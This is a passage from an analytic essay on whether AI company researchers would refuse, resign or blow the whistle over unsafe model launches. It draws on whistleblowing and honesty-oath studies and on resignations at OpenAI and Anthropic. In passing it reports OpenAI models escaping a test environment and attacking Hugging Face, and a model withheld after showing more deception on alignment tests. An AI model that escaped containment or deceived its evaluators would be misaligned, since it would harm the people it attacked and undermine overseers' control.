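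This evidence does not prove that options silenced anyone at the companies in the study. Call and colleagues compared each company with itself in other years, which rules out lasting differences between companies but not changes that coincided with the misreporting. A company that inflates its profits appears to be booming, so it may hire more people and grant more options for that reason. Its staff may also believe the reported profits and suspect nothing. In companies with few whistleblowers, fewer ordinary employees may have known about the fraud. In *Discussion of: Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Sloan described the evidence as "largely circumstantial" and asked for research that could rule out other explanations.

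The study could also understate the effect, because it includes only misreporting that led to a lawsuit. It leaves out any frauds that stayed hidden because options kept people silent.

*How Stock Options Influence Whistleblowing Intentions* sets out an argument that owning stock should make people more willing to report. Frauds tend to get worse the longer they last, so someone who cares about the company's long-term value should want to stop them early. This makes sense for an employee who can't sell for years and expects the truth to come out before then, but an employee who can sell soon might prefer that it come out after the sale.

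### Who exposes fraud, and what happens to them

Dyck and colleagues studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, reading about 800 news articles per case to find who first brought it to light. Employees did so in 17% of cases, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, the regulator whose job includes catching such frauds, in 7%. Employees are therefore an important safeguard against fraud, even though nobody assigned them to look for it.

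Employees exposed about 37 of the 216 frauds, or 17%, but the proportion of employees who speak up must be much lower. If ten employees knew about each fraud, 2,160 people knew and 37 of them, or fewer than 2%, exposed it. Ten is a guess, and the calculation leaves out people who complained only to their managers and those who came forward after a scandal had started, such as Sherron Watkins, whom the press called the Enron whistleblower. Still, the percentage would be low under any reasonable guess, because large frauds usually need the help of several people and others are likely to notice.

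Most employees who spoke up suffered for it. Of those whose names became public, 82% (about 14 of 17) said they had lost their jobs, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. More than a third of the employee whistleblowers hid their identities. A lawyer for one man who exposed problems at Xerox said his client would "never get a job in Corporate America again".

A larger study, *How Costly is Whistleblowing?* by Dey, Heese and Perez Cavazos, suggests that prediction is too gloomy for most whistleblowers. It examined up to 1,168 people who had accused companies of defrauding the US government. More than a third said they were fired, and only 21% said they faced no retaliation. But the average whistleblower found another job within about a year. Of 89 people whose careers the researchers traced through a professional networking site, 52% had moved to a job at least as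 good as the one they left. The true share could be lower, because people whose careers collapsed may be less likely to keep a profile there.

Dey and colleagues also estimated that whistleblowers earned 7.3% to 8.6% less than similar colleagues, or about $5,500 to $6,500 a year, even ten years later. Ordinary employees bore most of the loss, while managers seemed to avoid it. These estimates are rough because the researchers inferred income from people's neighbourhoods.

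A whistleblower who loses $6,500 a year would lose $65,000 in a decade. Once the initial waiting period for her equity has passed, the AI researcher would receive slightly more than that in a single month. Studies of ordinary workplaces therefore probably understate how much money she would give up by speaking out. But she may find another well-paid job more easily than a hospital billing clerk would.

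People seem more likely to speak up when they have more to gain or less to lose. Employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where whistleblowers can often claim part of the money the government recovers, but only 14% in other industries. The difference remained after Dyck and colleagues controlled for regulation and how hierarchical each industry was. Health-care workers may differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that many employees elsewhere also object to what they see but stay quiet because they would lose too much by speaking up.

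### What whistleblowers can tell us about conscience

Most well-known whistleblowers don't seem to be motivated by money. In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) randomly sampled 30 people from public lists of notable whistleblowers, with cases from 1978 to 2020. Judging motives from interviews and press reports, they found moral reasons in at least 26 cases (87%), financial motives in eight (27%) and a grudge in at least ten. Only four of the 30 used legal routes that could have paid them, so money might have mattered more if it had been on offer.

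Between 57% and 67% of these whistleblowers faced retaliation, and 43% to 57% suffered career damage. Beri and Baker give ranges because they couldn't establish the facts in every case. The lower figure counts only the known cases, and the higher one also includes the unclear ones. Four people received death threats. Between 17% and 30% ended up with better careers than before.

These cases show that conscience can be enough to make people speak out. Many of the 30 people did so even though they had no reward to hope for and good reason to expect punishment. A few AI researchers have also given up equity to speak out. But Beri and Baker's sample can't show how often conscience is enough, because it includes only people who spoke out and got results, a limitation they acknowledge.

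Suppose 1,000 people knew about the wrongdoing in these cases, and 26 of them reported it for moral reasons. If 900 of the 1,000 thought it was wrong, fewer than 3% of those with moral objections acted on them. If only 50 thought it was wrong, 52% did. The headline figure would be the same in both situations, because 26 of the 30 whistleblowers (87%) would have had moral motives. To tell the two apart, we would need to know what the silent colleagues thought. Beri and Baker looked for information about such colleagues but found too little to publish as data.

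The findings about what whistleblowers had to overcome may be more useful. Whistleblowers feared retaliation in at least 43% of cases and risked losing social standing in at least 47%. In at least 40%, they doubted that anyone would act on the report.

That doubt connects the last two steps in the researcher's chain. If the company became twice as likely to listen, the chance that her conviction changes the decision would rise from 3.4% to 6.7%. But she might also become more willing to speak because she expected an answer. If her chance of acting also rose from 30% to 45%, the overall chance would be about 10%. A company that ignores objections therefore also discourages people from raising them, and it may mistake their silence for agreement.

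### Oaths

People who doubt their own resolve can try to strengthen it in advance, most simply by taking an oath. There is reasonable evidence that some oaths help a little. *Effectiveness of ex ante honesty oaths in reducing dishonesty depends on content* (Zickfeld, Ścigała and colleagues, 2025) compared 21 honesty oaths with no oath. The 21,506 participants in Britain and the United States earned money by sorting numbers, then reported their income and paid tax only on what they reported, so they could gain by lying.

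Ten of the oaths significantly increased the share of income that people declared, by between 4.5 and 8.5 percentage points. According to IESE Insight's *Honesty oaths can help companies curb dishonest behavior*, the average gain across all the oaths was 3.9 points, and the best oath named the exact behaviour required, which was reporting income from the task honestly. That oath almost halved tax evasion. Oaths that appealed to morality or to responsibility towards others had surprisingly little effect.

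If this carries over to AI companies, a researcher would do better to promise not to sign the report if the model succeeds at the dangerous task more than 10 times in 100 than to vow to "develop AI responsibly". But the participants made their promise minutes before they had to keep it, and keeping it didn't mean giving up a share grant or annoying a manager. They declared 86% of their income overall, so the temptation can't have been very strong.

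Smaller studies of honesty oaths also give mixed support. In *Can We Commit Future Managers to Honesty?*, the proportion of dishonest messages in a game fell from 56% to 41% with an oath, but the statistical evidence for that overall drop was weak. *Commitment to honesty oaths decreases dishonesty* reports a small average benefit across several experiments, though in one of them the oath made people more dishonest.

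Findings in this field need particular care because an attractive one failed to replicate. In 2012 Lisa Shu, Nina Mazar, Francesca Gino, Dan Ariely and Max Bazerman reported that people filled in forms more honestly if they signed a statement of honesty at the top instead of the bottom. The finding was attractive because moving a signature line is easy. But in 2020 the same five researchers, with Kristal, Whillans and colleagues, reported in *Signing at the Beginning Versus at the End* that five related experiments had found no effect. They had then repeated one of the original experiments with a larger sample and a plan registered in advance, and again found no effect.

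The blog Data Colada later set out problems with the data behind the 2012 paper, and the journal retracted it in September 2021 (*Retraction for Shu et al., Signing at the beginning makes ethics salient*). The preprint of the big comparison of oaths, Zickfeld, Scigala and colleagues' *I Solemnly Swear I'm Up To Good*, also lists Mazar and Ariely among its more than 40 authors. Other teams should repeat this much larger study before a company relies on the result, though the shared authorship is no reason to dismiss it.

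### Giving away shares and promising to resign

An oath leaves the cost of keeping it unchanged. A researcher could try to reduce that cost by pledging to give her shares away, as Anthropic's founders have done with 80% of theirs. How much this helps depends on how much she cares about the charities. If L is the value of the shares she would lose, p is the proportion she has pledged, and w is how much she values a dollar given to charity compared with a dollar of her own, then

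Loss as she feels it = L × [(1 − p) + wp]

Just before her cliff, L is $830,000. If she has pledged 80% and doesn't care about the charities, she would feel a loss of $166,000. If she values a dollar given to charity half as much as her own, the loss is $498,000. If she values them equally, the loss is the full $830,000, and the pledge doesn't make resigning any easier. The pledge helps the most sincere donors least, and it might even make leaving harder for someone who has told a charity to expect the money.

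Refusing the equity altogether would remove this loss but leave her with less money to live on if she resigned. Neither approach protects her job, her friendships at work or her access to the company's models.

She could also write down in advance what would make her resign. For example, she might promise to leave within 30 days if the company releases a model that has exceeded its limit on the dangerous task and no outside reviewer has cleared the release. This takes Saunders's advice about racing and applies it to her own job. She would still give up just as much by leaving, but a written condition would make it harder for her to relax her standard without noticing.

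She would still have to decide whether the condition had been met, and motivated reasoning could affect that judgement too, so it would be safer to name someone outside the company to decide. She should also expect dangers she didn't foresee, and not assume that something is acceptable just because it doesn't meet the written condition.

A private promise is easy to break because nobody else knows about it. If a researcher gives written copies to people whose respect she values, the promise becomes a commitment device, an arrangement made in advance that penalizes breaking a promise or makes breaking it impossible. But the penalty has to be large enough to matter. A $5,000 bet with a friend won't make much difference to someone who would lose $830,000 by resigning. Public embarrassment might, though it would have less effect if her colleagues all broke the same promise and could reassure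 one another.

Zickfeld and colleagues didn't test promises that fall due years later or cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to keep, so their results only indirectly support this approach. In the Amsterdam experiment, about 96% of the students who imagined the situation expected to refuse or report, but only 23% of those who faced it did, about a quarter of the predicted share. If written promises to resign did no better, about ten of every 40 researchers who signed one would leave. A public promise with precise terms might do better than an answer to a questionnaire, but resigning also means giving up much more than saying no to a stranger in a laboratory does.

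## Refusing and resigning at AI companies

A few AI researchers have faced this choice, some of them publicly. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI's governance team in April 2024, after about two years, because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly once it got close to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the work people do. He also refused to sign the company's exit papers, although he expected the refusal to cost him nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. That equity made up about 85% of his family's wealth, so they would have had roughly $350,000 left.

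### OpenAI's exit papers

Employees normally keep their vested equity when they leave a company. OpenAI, however, sent departing employees a letter telling them to sign a release within 60 days if they wanted to keep their vested units, the form of equity it then granted. The release included a lifelong non-disparagement agreement, which barred them from criticising the company, and they had to promise not to reveal that the agreement existed. If they didn't sign, OpenAI's founding documents allowed it to cancel their units, and it could exclude them from tender offers. A researcher who resigned on principle therefore risked losing her equity if she refused to give up the right to criticise the company publicly. OpenAI had used such terms since at least 2019.

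Kokotajlo told the journalist Kelsey Piper about the terms, and she published the story in Vox in May 2024. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said he was embarrassed, hadn't known about the provision, and that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity. Piper then published documents that gave the company the power to do so, some with Altman's signature. Within days OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their vested equity, and Kokotajlo kept his. It also released them from the non-disparagement terms, except where the company had made the same promise to them.

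He kept his equity in the end, but he didn't know he would when he refused, so his refusal is still good evidence of his commitment. His refusal also worked unusually well. He could point to a specific document that OpenAI couldn't defend in public, and withdrawing it didn't delay any products. The company gave up much less than it would by holding back a model, and the change didn't address his reason for leaving.

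### Leike, Sharma and Hitzig

Jan Leike resigned from OpenAI in May 2024. He had co-led its superalignment team, which worked on controlling AI systems much smarter than people. He said that safety culture had lost out to new products (Goldman and Kahn, 2024, *Top OpenAI researcher resigns, saying company prioritized ‘shiny products’ over AI safety*). Altman replied that Leike was right and that the company had a lot more to do. Leike joined Anthropic the same month and continued similar research there.

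Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research team, resigned on 9 February 2026. In a letter to colleagues that he also posted online, he warned that "the world is in peril" and said he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026). Tech Brew (2026) reported that he also described constant pressure to set aside what mattered most and said he planned to study poetry. But he didn't name a decision he disagreed with, which left the company little to answer or change. Entrepreneur's article includes no reply from Anthropic.

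Zoë Hitzig, a research scientist at OpenAI, was much more specific when she resigned two days later in a *New York Times* essay. She objected to advertising in ChatGPT and said users had entrusted the chatbot with an "archive of human candor". OpenAI had said that it would label the ads and that they wouldn't influence the chatbot's answers. According to Tech Brew, Hitzig expected OpenAI to break these promises as the advertising business gave it stronger incentives to do so, and she compared the company's path to Facebook's. Her argument would apply even if the managers who made the promises meant them, because they could still abandon them once keeping them cost the company a lot of revenue.

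Entrepreneur gives no figure for what either resignation cost. Both reports came out within days of Hitzig's essay, too early to show whether it affected the advertising plan.

### Jacob Coxon

On 8 September 2026, the mathematician Jacob Coxon posted on X that he had resigned from Anthropic and that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". He had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code, and had worked at OpenAI from 2023 before moving to Anthropic in 2026. He wrote that many OpenAI staff hadn't grasped what was at stake, while Anthropic staff understood the danger but felt they had to get there first because nobody else would be as responsible (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*).

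Coxon told Mills, a reporter at Axios, that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. But he feared what would happen later, because a company under pressure to race has to "cut corners". Reporter.gr's *Ερευνητής της Anthropic αποχωρεί λόγω φόβων για «ανεξέλεγκτη» Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη*, citing *The Wall Street Journal*, says he found Anthropic's safety efforts sincere but had concluded that no company could develop AGI responsibly without government intervention or a coordinated slowdown.

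Coxon left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his equity there would have vested. Mills does not say how much the grant Coxon lost was worth. Coxon pointed out that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. But he still held OpenAI equity, so he had other wealth to fall back on and a stake in one of the two companies he was accusing.

His friends hadn't thought him especially likely to quit for ethical reasons, according to Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*. A former colleague at OpenAI called him a "normal researcher". Another friend had once tried to persuade him to stop working on pretraining because it could be dangerous, but he carried on. Personality tests didn't pick out the students who refused or reported in the Amsterdam experiment either. If friends can't tell who will act, a company probably can't tell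 when hiring.

Huamani (2026) reported in *‘Gambling with our lives’* that neither company immediately replied when the Associated Press asked for comment. An Anthropic spokesperson later said the company had long been open about AI's risks and was building models with strong safeguards, according to ContentGrip's *One resignation, 115 million views, and a Senate briefing*. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

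Two senior researchers who stayed at Anthropic backed much of what he said. Evan Hubinger, who leads its alignment science team, put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%, and said the company had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) with what people want. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees were more worried.

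### What happened after Coxon's post

The post drew more than 100 million views within days. Within about 48 hours, Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", a former Treasury minister in Britain called for an international treaty on superintelligence, and a Labour MP proposed banning "out-of-control" development (Lichtenberg 2026, *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*). Senator Bernie Sanders said he would soon introduce a bill to pause AI development. Hindustan Times reported that the leaders of rival AI companies agreed within days that the industry should slow down. Donald Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the United States needed.

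Much of this had started before the resignation. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. More than 1,100 employees of frontier AI companies, or more than 1,300 by Nolan's count, then signed a letter asking for tools to slow development deliberately. OpenAI and Anthropic had both paused some training before Coxon posted. Amodei had already called for the industry to slow down, and Sanders for AI safeguards.

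Later events are also hard to attribute to Coxon. On 28 September OpenAI cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. According to Voice of Sikkim's *David Robinson OpenAI Resignation*, the company's head of safety systems said the model had done poorly on alignment tests and shown more deception. Those results are enough to explain the decision without Coxon's influence, though public attention may have made them harder to ignore.

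Lichtenberg attributes the post's reach mostly to timing. Leike's 2024 post had drawn 6.1 million views, and Sharma's letter about 1 million in its first 48 hours. By September 2026 the public had turned against data centres, and 64% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey said building them rapidly was not a good thing. Lichtenberg also cites Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein's idea of an "availability cascade", in which people find a claim more plausible because they keep hearing it.

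Timing may explain the difference, but the messages also differed. Sharma's letter was cryptic, while Coxon wrote plainly that people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Senior colleagues publicly agreed with him, and researchers at safety nonprofits quickly spread his statements. After deciding to leave, he had asked members of the AI safety community for advice, which critics took as a sign of a coordinated campaign. Coxon says he made the decision on his own.

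The post probably gave politicians and executives a reason to speak when they did. To show that it changed their decisions, we would need evidence such as a senator who switched sides because of it, or company records showing that managers dropped a plan in response.

### David Robinson

Robinson, the former OpenAI safety lead, had a much larger role in safety decisions than Coxon. He oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches of OpenAI's most advanced models and helped draft its Preparedness Framework, which the company uses to judge whether a model is too risky to release. He wrote in an essay in *The Atlantic* on 3 October 2026 that the company "sprints from one launch to the next" without taking enough care, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*.

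Robinson objected to what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, in which the company releases a system, finds problems and then strengthens the safeguards. In an NPR interview transcribed in WBOI's *Ex-OpenAI safety lead David Robinson warns of 'broken' tech culture*, he said this had worked for chatbots but wasn't safe enough for systems that act in the world. He compared AI development with commercial flying, where a tired mechanic can tick the wrong box without causing a crash because other checks catch the mistake. He said AI companies don't yet have that kind of backup. He blamed OpenAI's culture as well as its rules.

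OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become "more capable than we can safely manage and secure", and that it pauses training or holds models back when necessary. It also said it was improving security and monitoring and working more with outside evaluators. The reports don't show that it began any of this because of Robinson, and it had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra before his essay appeared. Around the same time, it dismissed three safety researchers, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information.

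It isn't clear what Robinson gave up. After three and a half years, he had probably passed the initial waiting period for his equity, so he may have lost mostly future grants. He acknowledged hiring a public relations firm but said the decision to speak out was his alone. He called resigning from OpenAI "something of a cliché", as Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reported, and described himself as joining a parade of former colleagues.

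### What a resignation tells outsiders

Giving up money or a good job makes a warning more credible, because someone who didn't believe it would have little reason to make that sacrifice. But the sacrifice only shows that the person is sincere, and Coxon could be sincere about the danger and still be wrong. Hubinger and Marks made some of the same claims while keeping their jobs, so those claims don't depend on his sacrifice.

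Outsiders may learn very little about a large company from news of a protest resignation. Suppose a company has 1,000 researchers, each with a 2% chance of resigning in protest during a year if the company is reckless and a 0.5% chance if it is careful. The reckless company would lose about 20 researchers and the careful one about five. Both would almost certainly lose at least one, so hearing about one resignation barely helps an outsider tell which kind of company it is.

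The calculation changes if the outsider chose one researcher in advance because she trusted his judgement. On the same invented figures, he is four times as likely to resign from a reckless company as from a careful one. If she had put the chance that the company was reckless at 30%, his resignation should raise it to about 63%. The technology researcher J. Nathan Matias (2026) reacted to Robinson's exit in roughly this way. He called Robinson one of the most principled and pragmatic people he knew, and said that people should take notice when someone like that gives up on fixing a problem from inside. Because this was a friend's praise after the event, it is weaker evidence than a judgement recorded beforehand, but it is more informative than another name on a list.

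### Influence lost and pressure gained

A researcher who resigns, as Robinson did, can no longer take part in the company's decisions or write its next safety report. Suppose all 12 launches he worked on had been as dangerous as the one in the four-step example, and someone in his job had a 3.4% chance of changing each decision. Someone who stayed for all 12 would have had about a one-in-three chance of changing at least one decision, whereas a researcher can resign publicly only once.

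People with the most influence inside a company also tend to send the strongest signal by leaving, so the resignations that outsiders should take most seriously often do the most harm to safety inside the company. Coxon gave up much less influence, since he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had spent his career on pretraining, yet his post reached far more people than Leike's. People deciding whether to resign can't count on that kind of attention.

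Researchers who leave don't always lose their influence, though. Leike took his research to Anthropic, and Kokotajlo went on to lead a group that publishes forecasts of AI development. Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team in late August 2026 for METR, a research organisation that tests AI models. All three could go on working on AI safety, but none could still object to a launch at the company they had left.

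Resignations also change who remains. Suppose five of the nine people reviewing a launch want to delay it. If two of those five resign and the company replaces them with people who favour launching, the 5–4 majority for delay becomes a 6–3 majority for launching, although nobody has changed their mind. Fortune (2024) named eight people who left OpenAI after Leike and his co-lead, Ilya Sutskever. They may not all have left in protest, but losing even a few worried people can matter a lot in a small team.

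One departure can also prompt another. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that Rosie Campbell, the researcher who quit, cited a change in the company's culture after important colleagues had left. Yet some who stay may become more worried. Coxon noticed when Kokotajlo and others left OpenAI's safety team, and he resigned from the industry about two years later. Anonymous staff surveys could show which effect is larger.

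### Staying or going

People who stay often argue that someone less careful would replace them. Nolan reports Marks's view that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors. Hubinger said that Anthropic was trying its best, even though it had no plan yet for superintelligence. Another reason to stay is that safety researchers need access to advanced models. Leike made this point himself as he left OpenAI, calling his departure one of the hardest things he had ever done because the world urgently needed to work out how to control such systems, according to Fast Company Middle East's *Former OpenAI leader blasts company for ignoring ‘safety culture’*.

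Campbell argued that she could do more for safety from outside OpenAI. Robinson said that stronger incentives for safety would have to come from outside the companies. Coxon's objection was partly that he didn't want to take part in the race at all. He acknowledged that his resignation alone wouldn't slow it, according to Indulgexpress' *Anthropic researcher resigns, makes shocking claims about superintelligence*. The replacement argument doesn't address his objection, because someone who refuses to help with something they think is wrong can accept that another person will do it instead.

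But Coxon also wanted to change the outcome. He urged researchers at AI companies not to keep their heads down on the grounds that AI is coming anyway, and to use the moment to demand different conditions, according to a translation of his thread in Yeniçağ's *Kan donduran Aİ itirafi*. He thought the Hugging Face attack had made an agreement between American companies more achievable, and that racing to make AI safe before anyone else builds it requires extraordinary confidence that there is no better course. His case for leaving therefore depends partly on whether companies and governments can coordinate, and the argument for staying is stronger if they can't.

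The case for resigning also depends on the kind of work a researcher does. The company loses some of its ability to build more powerful models when a pretraining researcher leaves, at least until it replaces him, whereas losing a safety researcher makes it less able to notice what is wrong with those models. The same level of worry might therefore justify resigning from Coxon's job and staying in Robinson's.

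A researcher can resign later if she stays, but she may not be able to return if she leaves, so it makes sense to wait if she expects to learn something soon. But unless she has written down what would make her resign, she could use the same reasoning before every launch and never leave. She should also ask what she has changed by staying, because she can attend meetings without influencing decisions.

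### The people nobody counts

Kokotajlo, Leike, Sharma, Hitzig, Coxon and Robinson show that some people will give up a job over a safety or ethical concern. Their cases, like those of Beri and Baker's whistleblowers, don't show how often this happens, because they leave out the people who kept quiet. July's letter can't be used to estimate the rate either. The few public resignations since then amount to well below 1% of its 1,300 signatures, but asking for tools to slow AI development doesn't commit anyone to resigning, and people who didn't sign may have been just as worried.

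Other researchers may have objected and then accepted a good answer from their managers. Some may have persuaded the company to change its plans, and so had no reason to leave. Both would be successes for a safety commitment, but a list of resignations omits them, along with people who leave quietly. Benton left Anthropic before Coxon did, but only later wrote on X that "we may not survive this".

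OpenAI's exit papers make the early record especially hard to interpret. From at least 2019 until May 2024, employees who left in protest and signed the release could not criticise the company or explain their silence, so they looked the same from outside as contented employees who had found better jobs.

Those who do speak out may also be unusually able to bear the financial loss. Mills notes that people who left earlier, particularly from Google, had worked for years and presumably held vested stock. Coxon had his OpenAI equity. Kokotajlo's case is the only one in which the likely loss is known as a share of wealth. It was 85% of what his family owned, and few people would risk that much. A colleague with the same convictions, no savings and a work visa that depends on her employer might well have signed.

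## How staff views do and do not shape what the company does

If the researcher refuses to sign the test report, her managers can still launch the model. In the four-step example, her objection had a 20% chance of changing their decision. The real chance depends on how many colleagues agree with her, how much each of them knows, and how easily the company can do without her.

### How careful people can make up a reckless company

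The 2025 essay *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* begins with a scenario in which a company has two options and everyone knows the odds and consequences of each. Option A has a 10% chance of destroying the world and otherwise changes nothing. Option B is certain to lose the company 20% of its market share.

Suppose a company worth $100 billion must choose between a 10% risk of ending the world and a certain loss of a fifth of its market share. Almost any employee would choose to lose the market share. A company that cared only about money would take the risk, because the end of the world would leave its shares worth nothing, just as bankruptcy would. If its value is proportional to its market share, taking the risk leaves an expected $90 billion, while losing the market share leaves $80 billion. By that reasoning, it would accept any risk of catastrophe below 20%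 to avoid the loss.

The writer admits that the choice is artificial, and uses it to ask how a company could end up with A even if every employee preferred B. This can happen without anyone planning it, because companies compete and those whose ordinary habits favour revenue tend to outgrow the rest.

Hiring can select for people who underestimate a risk, even if no interviewer asks about it. Suppose the true risk of option A is 10%, and nine equally able candidates estimate it at 2%, 4%, 6% and so on up to 18%, so their average is correct. If only those who estimate 6% or less want the job, the company hires three people whose average estimate is 4%. A staff survey would then find sincere agreement that the risk is low.

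Information can also be divided between teams. The researcher knows that the model exceeded the limit on the dangerous task. Another team might know that users can bypass the filter that blocks such requests, and the sales team might have promised some customers a version with no filter. Each fact looks manageable by itself. Someone who knew all three would probably oppose the launch, but if the teams rarely talk, there may be no such person.

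Managers can also move objectors to less important work and give their jobs to people who comply. Each employee then expects a launch to happen whatever she does, so she sees little point in losing her position over it. Promotion has a slower effect, as people who help the company earn money rise and make the next set of decisions.

### A reply from inside OpenAI

A commenter on *Irresponsible Companies Can Be Made of Responsible Employees* who worked at OpenAI thought that selective hiring was "very real". They said that many people who worried about extinction refused to join OpenAI, and that the employees who cared most tended to leave, largely because of stress. By their account, the vast majority of the staff didn't take the risk seriously, so the company rarely had to overrule them about it.

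Growth can shrink the share of employees who worry about catastrophe. According to one commenter who worked there, OpenAI had roughly doubled in size every year since they joined. If 40 of a company's 100 employees are worried, and it doubles three times without hiring anyone else who is, the worried share falls from 40% to 5%, even if nobody leaves or changes their mind.

The commenter doubted that dividing information among staff mattered much. In their view, OpenAI had not often restricted who knew what, and knowing more would not have made many people worry. They thought teams in a large company stop talking to one another mostly because keeping in touch takes effort.

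Promotion seemed to matter more. Staff got resources and promotions for work that was obviously useful to the company, so safety research did much better if it also improved the model or prevented an embarrassing failure in a current product. A company run this way can employ many safety researchers and still have few people studying dangers that its current products don't pose.

The commenter knew of only one person whom OpenAI had arguably fired for acting on worries about extinction, in complicated circumstances, and guessed that most people with such worries left because they felt sidelined. The comment predates OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in 2026. According to Rob Wiblin, who hosts the 80,000 Hours podcast, the three said the company gave each of them a different, weak reason in meetings held at the same hour. OpenAI later said there had been a more serious breach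 of trust but didn't say what it was. *The Wall Street Journal* traced the firings to an investigation into leaks.

Wiblin campaigns for staff to object publicly, so he isn't a neutral source. If the three did leak sensitive information, their dismissal doesn't show that OpenAI punishes people for worrying. But colleagues who can't find out why the three were dismissed may still become more careful about what they say, and very few dismissals can have that effect.

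### Twenty people with the same blind spot

Having many objectors might make up for each one's weak position. If 20 people each have an independent 3.4% chance of stopping a bad decision, there is about a 50% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all 20 share the same blind spot, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of stopping the decision stays near 3.4%.

Most groups are probably somewhere in between. In some cases nobody can stop the decision, because they all miss the danger or all take it to a manager who won't listen. Suppose they act independently in the remaining cases, and each person's overall chance is still 3.4%.

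| Bad decisions that nobody in the group can stop | Each person's chance in the other cases | Chance that the group stops a bad decision |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4% | 50% |
| Half | 6.8% | 38% |
| 90% | 34% | 10% |
| 96.6% | 100% | 3.4% |

If everyone in a group shares a blind spot that covers 90% of cases, hiring 20 more people of the same kind leaves the group's chance of noticing a problem at 10%. Adding one outsider with an independent 3.4% chance raises it to 13%.

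Selective hiring gives staff shared blind spots, and in Bénabou's model, leaders who ignore bad news have the same effect. A company that wants its staff to act as a safeguard should therefore care at least as much about how much their views differ as about how many of them are worried.

### George the chemist

People who see a danger may still decide that objecting is pointless. The commenter from OpenAI said staff "absolutely do" argue that someone else would do the work if they didn't, and that another company would continue if OpenAI stopped.

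The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the replacement argument its best-known test in "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973). George has a doctorate in chemistry, poor health and small children, and he can't find work. An older colleague offers to get him a job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The colleague replies that the research will continue anyway, and that if George refuses, the job will go to a man without his scruples, who would probably pursue the research with more enthusiasm.

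If outcomes are all that matter, George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected that a utilitarian has to find this answer obvious, when many people would doubt that it is right. He argued that each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, as distinct from what we fail to prevent others from doing. George has built part of his life around opposing these weapons. Williams thought that demanding he drop that opposition as soon as a calculation of outcomes goes against it is an attack on his integrity.

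Korsgaard would say that taking the job is incompatible with George's practical identity. Someone who refuses for that reason is predictable, since telling him about a worse replacement won't change his mind. A George who looks only at outcomes might take almost any job if he believed the next candidate was worse. But outsiders who want fewer weapons might prefer that George accept, as long as he did work more slowly than the replacement and years in the laboratory didn't change him.

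The argument also holds only if a replacement exists. George's colleague knows who the other candidate is, but an AI researcher usually has to guess. The 2025 essay points out in a footnote that finding a replacement takes time and that the replacement is probably less skilled, or the company would have hired that person first. Suppose the search takes four months and the new researcher is 10% less effective. Over two years, the company loses those four months and a tenth of the other twenty, or a quarter of the work it would have got. That is a real loss, though it may make little difference to a project with hundreds of researchers.

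### Being replaceable in the laboratory

Economists have tested how people behave when they expect someone else to do the harm anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2020), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, let participants either take €10 and have a healthy young mouse gassed, or take nothing and let it live for about two more years. Some participants decided alone. Others made the same choice in groups of eight, where all eight mice died if even one person took the money, so each person's choice was unlikely to be "pivotal", meaning that it would settle the outcome.

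In Falk and Szech (2017), an earlier version of the paper, 46.0% of people deciding alone chose to kill, compared with 58.6% of those in groups. Every mouse in every group died. The animals were surplus laboratory mice that would otherwise have been gassed, but participants learned this only afterwards.

The rule that one person's agreement was enough to kill the mice did more damage than the change in people's behaviour. Even if group members had refused as often as people deciding alone, 54% of the time, the chance of all eight refusing would have been only about 0.7%. The opposite rule, under which all eight must agree before any mouse dies, would have saved nearly all of them, because the chance of all eight agreeing would have been about 0.2% if each agreed 46% of the time. A launch that goes ahead if any one manager will sign is therefore much harder to stop than one that needs every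 manager's signature, even with the same people.

Much of the difference seemed to come from whether people believed their own choice would decide the outcome. Of the 17 people who guessed that nobody else in their group would kill, only one did. Yet about 18% of those who were certain that they couldn't affect the outcome still refused the €10. They reasoned as Williams thought George might, and the experiment suggests that such people are a minority.

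Falk and Szech repeated the experiment with a charity for children with cancer. Participants could keep €10 or give the charity €15, and in groups of eight, one selfish choice cancelled the whole group's donation. Of those deciding alone, 39.7% kept the money, compared with 58.3% in groups that chose simultaneously and 72.1% in groups that chose one after another. In the sequential groups, once someone had taken the money, almost everyone after them did too, and only two of the 30 groups made their donation. When people played a second time, selfish choices rose by 12.5 to 14.2 percentage points in the groups but by less than one point among those deciding alone.

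The choices made in sequence most closely resemble competition between AI companies, which can see what their rivals have already released. A researcher who hears that another company launched a similar model without waiting for more tests may reasonably believe her objection matters less. The second round suggests that this belief would get stronger with each launch she fails to stop.

### Knowing it is wrong and doing it anyway

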